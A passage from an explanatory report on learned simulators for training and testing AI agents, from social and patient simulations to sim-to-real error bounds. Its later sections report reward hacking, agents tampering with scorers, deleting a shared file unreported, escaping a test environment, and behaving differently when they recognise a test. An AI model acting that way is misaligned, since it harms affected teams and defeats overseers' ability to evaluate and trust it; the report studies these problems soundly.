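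Bin Tareaf's bargaining experiment tests whether agents adapt to new incentives. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the altered version, the second player gets 40 points for refusing, so accepting 30 would leave it worse off. Only one of the 12 models correctly adjusted the lowest offer it would accept, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. A third began refusing offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to that of people in the ordinary game, and it seems to have reproduced that well-known result instead of calculating from the new payoffs.

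A published forecast can change behavior too. Imagine that 900 drivers would normally use a bridge, and that every two drivers in the published forecast persuade one driver to stay away:

actual number = 900 − forecast / 2.

If the authorities announce 900 drivers, only 450 come. A forecast of 600 proves right because it deters 300 of the 900 drivers who would otherwise come (900 − 600/2 = 600). Finding that forecast requires an estimate of how strongly drivers react to forecasts, which traffic records from before the first forecast can't provide. Predictions about elections, bank failures and shortages can also change how people behave, and in a bank run the reaction makes the prediction come true.

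### Institutions and their unwritten rules

A simulated benefits office can follow the written law exactly and still differ from the real one. Suppose the real office accepts late forms from people who have been in hospital, and its inspectors always give two warnings before a fine. Staff may never have recorded these habits, and may drop them when a new law increases their workload. A model based only on the statute would be wrong about both the present system and the effect of the reform.

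Simulations can get the effects of even a simple institution wrong. Bin Tareaf let players of the common-pot game punish each other by giving up one point for every three points they took away. In human experiments, this raises contributions. In the simulations, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison. The models that gave up the most points to punish others tended to have the largest falls. An agent trained to govern such a society would learn that penalties make people less cooperative.

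### No record of the alternative

A flight simulator's designers can fly the real aircraft and compare. For a country that raised its school leaving age, the effect on earnings is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0),

where Y(1) is what people earned after the change and Y(0) what they would have earned without it. Nobody can observe Y(0), because that history did not happen. A randomized trial can estimate the average effect across many schools or towns, but not the effect of a new constitution or a change of currency, which applies to everybody at once. A simulator will produce a precise-looking Y(0) for these cases as well, with nothing to check it against.

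A simulator can be tested on past events, but their outcomes are often in the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues' twins behaved as people do in a famous experiment on default options, where most people keep whatever has been chosen for them, but the effect disappeared in a new experiment on defaults. A fair test therefore needs events that happened after the model's training, or unpublished results.

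Such events may be rare. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese report on the simulation industry, warns that reproducing the past is not the same as predicting the future. Its example is Aaru, a rival of Simile that builds simulated populations quickly from public and licensed data. Aaru closely reproduced a complex survey by the consulting firm EY in a day, but got the 2024 American presidential election wrong. One miss is weak evidence, since even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong about a close race, but presidential elections happen only every four years. It would take about 37 of them, or almost 150 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a forecaster who picks the winner 70 per cent of the time from someone tossing a coin.

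### The bitter lesson

One argument that simulated societies will become accurate comes from the history of AI. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. On this view, language models should overtake hand-written social rules just as search and learning overtook hand-written chess strategy. Simile says it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI* (Biddulph, 2026) suggests that a language model already simulates people roughly, and that a bit of extra training could make it simulate any particular person robustly.

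Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, reply that Sutton's examples don't cover this case. In chess, expert rules and computer search were both meant to find winning moves, but social simulation replaced hand-written agents with models trained for a different task, predicting text. That text usually describes what someone did and what followed, but not what that person would have gained by acting differently. They also argue that a text predictor has nothing to gain or lose, while cooperation is a problem only for those who could gain by letting others down. They therefore expect language models to be adequate for simulating the spread of rumors or conventions, but not bargaining, punishment or the design of institutions.

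Downes and colleagues' own experiment offers limited support. They had 540 agents draw supplies from a shared store for eight periods. In one version, each agent began with 50 units, lost 20 per period and dropped out at zero, so it had to take an average of at least 13.75 per period to last. Between 22 and 32 per cent of these agents, depending on the model, ran out because they took too little. None of the 540 always took the maximum, whereas in a different game about 30 per cent of people contribute nothing and rely on others' contributions. But as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, their program gave every agent whatever it asked for, so taking more could not hurt the others. Because the agents faced no dilemma, the absence of selfish ones doesn't show how agents would behave in one.

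The claim about stakes is also weaker than it seems, because a model with nothing at stake itself could in principle learn how people with money at risk behave, if its training data included enough of their decisions. Downes and colleagues make a stronger argument about those data, since text mostly records the choice somebody made and leaves out the alternatives.

Other results fit their division fairly well. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, 10 of the 12 models formed a shared convention, but no model's cooperation rate in the two-player game fell within the human range. Interviews improved Park and colleagues' predictions of attitudes but not of choices about money. Larger models did not consistently behave more like people. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest came closest to people in a number-choosing game, but the larger of two Qwen2.5 models was further from people than the smaller one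 in the common-pot game.

Adding data about real people's behaviour does help. When Park and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on other participants' answers, its accuracy on survey questions rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. Surveys can supply a lot of this data because asking another thousand people is fairly cheap. Adding personas is even cheaper, and Huxiu describes a project called MatrAIx that has created 8.3 billion of them. But a persona adds no new observation of how anyone behaves. A useful new observation of a national reform may require another country to adopt it.

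Downes and colleagues suggest training agents in games where their choices have lasting consequences for themselves and others. They would then check whether the population contains cooperators, free riders and punishers in the same proportions as human populations. They concede that agents with their own interests would not necessarily have human interests, so researchers would still have to run the same games with people.

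## Simulated experiments and simulated patients

Laboratory experiments are much easier to repeat than national reforms, but each one still costs money and may take weeks. Scientists therefore train *surrogate models* on past experiments to predict the outcome of a new one from its conditions, such as the molecule and the dose. The scientists, or an AI agent, can then try thousands of ideas in the model and send only the most promising to the laboratory.

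### Choosing among 10,000 molecules

Suppose a laboratory wants molecules that bind to a certain protein. It has 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them would bind, though nobody knows which. If each test costs c and a share p of the tested molecules bind, then on average

cost per hit = c / p.

At $200 a test, picking molecules at random costs $20,000 per hit, because p is only 0.01.

Now suppose a surrogate model selects 60 of the 100 binders, but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900 molecules, which is 495. Only 10.8 per cent of the 555 molecules it selects bind, but the cost per hit falls to $1,850, about one-eleventh of the cost without the model.

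The saving also has to cover the cost of the training data. If the laboratory ran 5,000 earlier tests to train the model, at a cost of $1 million, it breaks even after finding about 55 binders, which is nearly all of those the model selected. Its net saving is much larger if other laboratories have already published suitable data.

The same model would have a much lower hit rate on a harder target. If only 10 of the 10,000 molecules bind, the model selects six of them and about 500 that don't bind, so the hit rate is 1.2 per cent. Hit rates can therefore be used to compare two models only if they worked on the same problem. The laboratory also never learns about the binders the model rejected unless it tests some of the rejects.

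### Weather, molecules and cells

Yang prefers learned simulators in science too, because real experiments often involve things nobody modelled. How well these simulators work depends on how much data there is and what it covers.

Weather forecasting has the best data. Weather services hold decades of measurements from ground stations, balloons and satellites, and within days they can compare each forecast with what happened. They also correct the model's picture of the atmosphere several times a day. For a single temperature, the simplest correction is

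x_new = x_forecast + K(y − x_forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²),

where y is the measurement, and σ_f and σ_y are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. If the forecast was 12 degrees with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer shows 10 degrees with a typical error of 1, then K is 0.8 and the next forecast starts from 10.4 degrees. These corrections stop errors from building up week after week.

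Neural networks have done very well under these conditions. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of records, beat the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. These networks still depend heavily on conventional physics, because a physics-based model filled the gaps between instruments in their training records. Forecasters also only have to predict what the atmosphere will do by itself, whereas chemists want to know what will happen after an intervention, and past records help with that only if somebody has tried something similar.

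In molecular dynamics, scientists know the equations but can't simulate them for long enough. Like a physics engine, the program advances in small time steps, but atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). Following a protein for one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, and a computer that simulates 500 nanoseconds a day would need about five and a half years.

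Learned models can skip most of these steps. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in 2025, learned from more than 200 milliseconds of such simulations, and from known protein structures and laboratory measurements of stability. It generates thousands of a protein's possible shapes per hour on one graphics chip, and estimates the energy differences between them to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. That is accurate by the field's standards, but at room temperature an error of this size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five. BioEmu also predicts how common each shape is, but doesn't predict how quickly a protein changes from one to another.

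Cell biology has neither complete equations nor dense records. Humans have about 20,000 genes, so researchers could switch off about 200 million different pairs, and the effect of switching off each pair may differ between cell types. *VCBench* (2026) points out that even large screening experiments cover a small fraction of the combinations, and that laboratories differ in their protocols and in the genes they measure. The usual way of measuring a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a treatment. They have to compare treated cells with untreated ones, which may have differed from the start in ways nobody recorded.

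### Virtual cells against simple baselines

A *virtual cell* is a model that predicts how an intervention, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, will change a cell's state. The state is usually the activity of thousands of genes. *MRFlow* (2026) tests such models against three simple baselines. One predicts no change, another predicts the average result of all the interventions in the training data, and the third is a plain regression.

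Elaborate models often fail to beat baselines like these. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models on cells in which researchers had activated two genes at once. Their baseline added the effects of activating each gene separately, so it could not predict any interaction between the two. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline. More than a year later, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) states that simple baselines often match the specialised models.

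The baselines also do well partly because some measures reward predicting changes that all interventions share. Suppose switching off any gene stresses the cell and changes the activity of the same 100 genes, plus five others specific to the gene switched off. A baseline that always predicts the average response gets 100 of the 105 changes right, but it makes the same prediction for every gene, so it is useless for deciding which one to test as a drug target. *VCBench* reports that simple linear methods can likewise agree well with the data overall and still be wrong about which genes respond, and that measures focused on the effects of one particular intervention can reveal advantages of deep learning. Even so, there is little reason to trust a model whose ordinary prediction error is higher than that of simple addition.

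Predictions are harder still for a new type of cell. The Virtual Cell Challenge, an open competition with hidden test data, requires entrants to predict the effects of treatments in cell lines they have seen only untreated. An entrant could copy results from a well-studied line if it were similar enough to the new one. *Virtual Cell Research Campaign* measured this similarity by comparing gene activity in untreated cells, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. It found that the six test lines were less similar to their closest public lines (0.75 to 0.84) than the main training lines were to one another (0.84 to 0.92).

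### Predicting a training run

Machine-learning experiments are easier to learn from because computers run them and can log every result. They can still be slow. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that AI agents spend much of their time on ideas that don't improve the score.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a checked report on a machine-learning task's data and asked them to predict which of two proposed solutions would score higher, without running either. The models chose correctly in 61.5 per cent of 18,438 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers then built an agent, FORE-AGENT, that predicts first and runs code only to verify its choices. It converged six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and it scored 6 per cent higher.

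Even a weak predictor can give a large speed-up, because comparing ideas is much faster than running them. If an agent has eight ideas and picks one by a knockout tournament, the best idea has to win three comparisons. If the predictor is right 61.5 per cent of the time, the best idea wins all three about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick. The agent will usually miss the best idea, but the tournament takes almost no time, while running all eight programs might take a day. Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was well calibrated, meaning that they were right more often when they were more confident. An agent can therefore reserve its computing for comparisons where the models are unsure.

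Training a model to simulate experiments helps, as it did with simulated software. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on records of past programs and their results. On 17 tasks, it predicted the outcomes of new programs better than language models given only instructions. Many of the scores were easy to predict from statistics for the task as a whole. Predicting why a program would crash was harder, because changing one line can produce a different error, and copying the outcome of a similar program rarely gave the right cause. The model was worst at predicting whether a program would run out of time, which it had to estimate from the size of the network and the data.

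The same experiment gives different scores when it starts from different random numbers, which sets a minimum error for any prediction of its score. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgement about research, measured this variation by running 24 experiments nine times each.

### Proteins that someone has to make

Designing a protein on a computer is now fast, but someone still has to make the protein and test it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the protein company Onava carried out the laboratory tests. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then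 supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In two further experiments, the GPT models redesigned parts of antibodies that already bound to their targets.

| Design task | Tested | Bound to the target | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9 |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70 |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66 |

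The first row differs from the others because changing part of a protein that already binds is much easier than inventing one. Even among the new proteins, success depended heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 hits for the inflammatory protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. The overall hit rate of 11 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the results for TrkA.

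For comparison, the original RFdiffusion paper reported a hit rate of 19 per cent for that specialised design model. The two figures don't show which system is better, because the targets and screening differed. The 10.9 per cent also doesn't measure GPT-6.2's contribution alone, since the specialised models may have rejected many bad designs before Onava made anything.

Scores calculated without a laboratory look more favourable. On MotifBench, which tests whether a design contains a required piece of structure, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent. But OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, an account of an earlier project, describes such computer-only tests as "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins. Even when a protein binds its target, later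 tests have to show that it leaves other targets alone, stays stable, has the desired effect in the body and is safe before it can become a drug.

### A patient made from a case report

Simulated patients let a doctor go back to the first appointment and order a different test, which isn't possible with real patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis, and announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The study's simulated patients came from 304 difficult cases in *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records.

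| Cases | MAI-DxO correct (%) | Generalist physicians correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83 | 36 with reference materials, 22 without |
| Emergency department cases | 80 | 47 |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in an earlier version of the study, which covered only the published cases. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case report, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what a clinician could learn from each question or test. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and four or five counts as correct.

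MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favorite diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a hospital patient in alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

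A case report doesn't include every test a doctor might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a test was missing, but this revealed that the doctor was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without labeling it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, with both real and invented results, and flagged eight as possible problems. They concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

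The review shows that the invented results were plausible, but nobody can know what the missing tests would have shown. The Gatekeeper also has the diagnosis when it invents a result, so the result will probably fit the disease better than a real one might. Real tests produce false alarms, and if each of seven tests has a 5 per cent chance of one, about 30 per cent of patients will get at least one. Training only on cases where every result fits the diagnosis would give an AI little incentive to learn to question test results.

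Real patients are also unreliable. Someone who has secretly drunk hand sanitizer may deny it, whereas the Gatekeeper answers direct questions truthfully and in clinical language. The AI can uncover more of the case report by asking questions and ordering tests, but the simulated patient's condition never changes, even while a test is under way, and the AI can't prescribe anything. The simulation could therefore teach an AI which question to ask next, but not whether a treatment works.

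The published cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a serious disease in someone who doesn't have it. That rate matters a great deal in ordinary practice. If one in 1,000 tired patients has a rare disease and the system wrongly diagnoses it in 5 per cent of the rest, it will give about 50 false alarms for every real case. The emergency cases are more typical, but ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes them as admission records, so they presumably leave out many people whom doctors examined and sent home.

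The comparison with physicians also needs care because they were generalists working alone, while a hospital would refer such cases to specialists. In the earlier version of the study, they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and could not look anything up. In the *Science* study, access to reference materials raised their score on the published cases by 14 points, but they still trailed the AI by 47 points. The AI's lead in this simulation is therefore too large to be explained by the lack of reference materials, though it could be much smaller against a team of specialists.

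The AI probably didn't succeed by memorising answers. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases while developing the system, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases.

Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Microsoft has not said when the study will start.

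## How a simulator's errors reach the agent

An agent trained in a simulator learns to do whatever earns reward there, and it can't tell which part of that reward comes from a mistake in the simulator. For example, an agent trained only on Microsoft's simulated patients might learn to trust every test result.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the differences between a simulator and reality into four kinds. An agent that works for an online shop could meet all of them:

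- *Observation*: the agent receives different information. Simulated customers write correct English, while real ones make typing errors or write in Chinese.
- *Action*: the agent has different options, or its commands take effect differently. The simulator has one tool for cancelling orders, but the company's system has three with almost the same name.
- *Transition*: the same action has a different result. The simulated tool always answers at once, while the real one sometimes times out or returns half a record.
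- *Reward*: the score leaves out something people care about. The simulator rewards a correct refund, but the company also pays for every call to its systems and loses customers who have to wait.

Robots have the same problems when a camera image is blurred, a motor responds late, a glazed surface is slippery, or a scoring rule counts a loose part as properly inserted.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with a study by Zheng Luo and colleagues on requests in several languages. A customer might ask in Chinese for a green mug. The agent understands the request and picks the right search tool but enters the colour in Chinese, and the shop's database accepts only "green". GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 per cent with English requests to 28.5 per cent with Chinese ones, and the other models' rates rose even more.

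| Error rate (%) | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is far rarer in training data, so poor knowledge of the language is unlikely to be the main cause. Foreign-language tool descriptions also lower agents' performance. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate fell from 68 per cent with all descriptions in English to 55 per cent with descriptions in five languages, and most of the drop came with the first added language.

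Developers can often repair a mismatch once they know about it. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* that training on correct examples greatly reduced the language errors, and that more complicated reinforcement learning added little. Domain randomization also depends on developers' awareness, since it works only for properties they thought to vary.

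It is less clear which kind of mismatch does the most damage. Liu and colleagues say in one place that it is a mismatch in the reward, and in another that it is a mismatch in the transition. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 disturbed cases and found that performance fell most when the tools' outputs were altered. Such rankings depend on how severe the testers make each disturbance, since a timeout on every call will do more harm than one misspelt word.

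### How small errors accumulate

If a simulator has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 100-step rollout contains no error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a simulator has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, about one in 23,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps will be error-free. For 95 per cent of 100-step rollouts to be error-free, the error rate would have to be about one in 2,000 steps.

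A rollout with errors can still be useful for training. The effect on the agent depends on how much the errors change a policy's *value*, its expected total reward. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by gᵗ, where the *discount* g is slightly below 1. With g = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − g), or 100. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, bounds the error in a value estimated with a simulator.

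The lemma uses a measure of the simulator's error at a single step. If a nudged cup stays upright with probability 0.95 and the simulator gives 0.96, the simulator has assigned 0.01 of the probability to the wrong outcome. This amount is the *total variation* between the true and simulated distributions. Let e be its largest value over all states and actions.

Now take one policy and compare its true value V(s), starting from state s, with its value V̂(s) in the simulator. Each equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

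V(s) = r(s) + g Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + g Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Here P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = g Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + g Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′).

Let D be the largest difference between the two values in any state. The sum with P(s′|s) in front is an average of such differences, so it can't exceed D. The other sum is the effect of the misplaced probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, all values lie between 0 and R/(1 − g), so moving a share e of the probability from one state to another changes the average by at most eR/(1 − g). Therefore

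D ≤ gD + g·e·R/(1 − g),

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ g·e·R/(1 − g)².

The square appears because a longer horizon adds steps at which the simulator can go wrong and makes more future reward depend on each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma is too pessimistic about long horizons. It lets the simulator misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, even when it has already misplaced all of it. They derived a tighter limit,

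R/(1 − g) − R/(1 − g(1 − e)),

and proved that no lower limit holds in every case. The table gives both limits for R = 1.

| Largest possible value, 1/(1 − g) | Error per step (%) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 495 | 83 |

An error of 1 per cent per step changes the value by less than a tenth of its maximum over a short horizon, but could change it by half the maximum over a horizon ten times as long.

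In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the world has two states and a slip is never undone. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step the cup stands on the shelf. In the simulator the cup never falls, but in reality it has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, and then it stays on the floor. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 50. If the robot instead has a 50 per cent chance at each step of putting a fallen cup back, the real value rises to about 98, even though the simulator is still wrong by 1 per cent per step. Crude simulators can work for walking robots for the same reason, since the robots can recover from small errors. A shattered cup or an irreversible payment is closer to the worst case.

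The lemma also assumes that the simulator's error is at its largest in every state, although a policy may rarely visit the states where the error is large. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator. A simulator that models pouring water badly can still be good enough for training a robot to stack dry cups.

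Small errors in the reward do less damage than small errors in the predicted dynamics, because their effect grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). With a discount factor of g = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the value by at most 1 point out of 100. But a judge that gives full marks for a broken cup makes an error of 1, and the agent can return to that error in every rollout.

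### Why training finds the errors

Random testing can make a flawed simulator look accurate. For example, a physics engine might have a fault that makes a cup stick to a robot's gripper at one unusual angle. If one random grasp in 1,000 uses that angle, the fault raises the measured success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. But reinforcement learning will make that grasp more likely each time it succeeds, until the policy uses it in almost every rollout. An equally large error that made the cup too slippery at that angle would do less harm, because the policy would learn to avoid the grasp and would only miss a good option.

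Choosing the policy with the best simulated score is enough to make its success rate look too high. Suppose 100 policies each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates are right on average but typically off by 5 percentage points. The policy with the best score will appear to succeed about 62 per cent of the time. With 10,000 such policies, the best score will be about 69 per cent.

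The 2022 survey describes this effect with a second form of the simulation lemma, whose bound depends on the simulator's error on the recorded data and on how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Training changes the policy, so it tends to increase that difference even when the simulator stays the same. Lobel and Parr add that a policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the error in value, because the simulator may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the worse one.

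In a classic example, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game Doom, where it had to survive monsters' fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing and could even extinguish fireballs that were starting to form. In the most exploitable version of the learned game, agents got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time, but in the real game they did worse than an agent that moved at random. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this "playing the model, not the game". Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the learned game more random, so that such tricks no longer worked reliably. An agent trained in this harder version solved the real game.

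*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such opportunities nearly always exist. A simulator is exploitable, by its definition, if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) but J_real(π) < J_real(π′),

where J is a policy's value. In other words, the simulator prefers the policy that is worse in reality. When an agent can adjust its action probabilities by any amount, every simulator has such a pair unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. The reason is that a small change to a policy alters both its simulated and its real value. Unless every change that raises one also raises the other, some change will improve the simulated score and make the real one worse.

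The result also holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. However, the theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states. It also doesn't show that a learning algorithm will produce a loss or that the loss will be large, since the two policies in a pair may differ by a fraction of a point.

### Cheating by current agents

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and today's language-model agents do it at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose,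 and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
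| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But the test covers finished models, so it doesn't show how they learned to cheat or what they would do after more training in a flawed simulator. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed cheating even in text versions of simple grid puzzles.

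Even a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent can matter in training. If a model makes eight attempts at each problem, it will cheat at least once on about 6 per cent of problems. On a hard problem, the other seven attempts may all be honest failures. If the verifier passes the cheat, GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt −0.125, so training on that problem reinforces only the cheating.

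Sometimes the flaw lets an agent escape the simulator. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

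### Shared blind spots

AI-built simulators have an additional weakness when related language models supply the environment, the judge and the agent. In the earlier example of the Chinese request for a green mug, a language model simulating the shop can process Chinese, so it may return green mugs even though the real database would find none. A judge based on a similar model would also rate the search and its result as sensible. The agent then gets full reward for a call that would fail in the real shop, and further training reinforces the habit.

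Adding a judge to check a simulator helps much only if the two fail in different cases. If the simulator makes an error in 5 per cent of rollouts and an independent judge misses 5 per cent of those errors, only 0.25 per cent of rollouts contain an undetected error. If the judge has the same gap in its knowledge as the simulator, it misses all the errors and the figure stays at 5 per cent. Training can also worsen a judge's weaknesses, as when Qwen-AgentWorld learned to praise its own replies.

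Models from different companies can share mistakes too, like the three in EnvSimBench that rejected ordinary latitudes. All five models in Liu and colleagues' table, each from a different developer, made many more errors when the request was in Chinese. The table gives only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the models failed on the same requests. Still, a developer can't assume that a second company's model will catch the first one's errors.

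A differently trained model can still expose some of the problem, as an unfamiliar simulated user did for Suh and colleagues' assistant. A program that follows the real database's rules would be even more independent. For example, it would find no mug with a Chinese color name, even if the request were reasonable.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also notice that it is in a simulator and behave differently there. The clues can be small, such as customers who are always polite, invented company names or an order history that began yesterday. If the agent recognises a share q of the tests and behaves well in all of those, but cheats at rate p in the others, testers will measure

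measured rate = (1 − q) · p.

An agent that cheats in 10 per cent of real jobs, but never in a test it recognises, will cheat in only 2 per cent of tests if it recognises 80 per cent of them. Running more tests of the same kind reduces the random error in that figure but doesn't bring it closer to 10 per cent.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation that the models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show. Flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often when unaware of a test and never when aware of one, but Sol recognized half of the simulations and Astra three quarters. *GPT-6 Astra's System Card Reveals Real Alignment Red Flags*,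 a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, goes further and reports that OpenAI describes Astra as acting differently when it believes someone is watching.

An agent's ability to recognize a simulation can affect training as well as testing. If every practice rollout contains the same clue that it is simulated, the agent is never rewarded or penalized for what it does without that clue. Its good behavior may carry over to real work, but scores from the simulator can't show whether it will. Using real past tasks removes some clues, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training. Neither measure prevents an agent from working out that a new situation is artificial.

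### Short rollouts, ensembles and pessimism

The simplest remedy for accumulating errors is to stop the simulation early. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far a simulator can safely look ahead. Let m be the largest disagreement that the developers will tolerate, meaning that the simulator and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than m points each. With rewards between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

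H = [1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/e)] / 2.

If m is 1 and the simulator's error is 1 per cent per step, the horizon H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent extends H to about 33 steps, so a simulator has to become ten times as accurate for the agent to look three times as far ahead.

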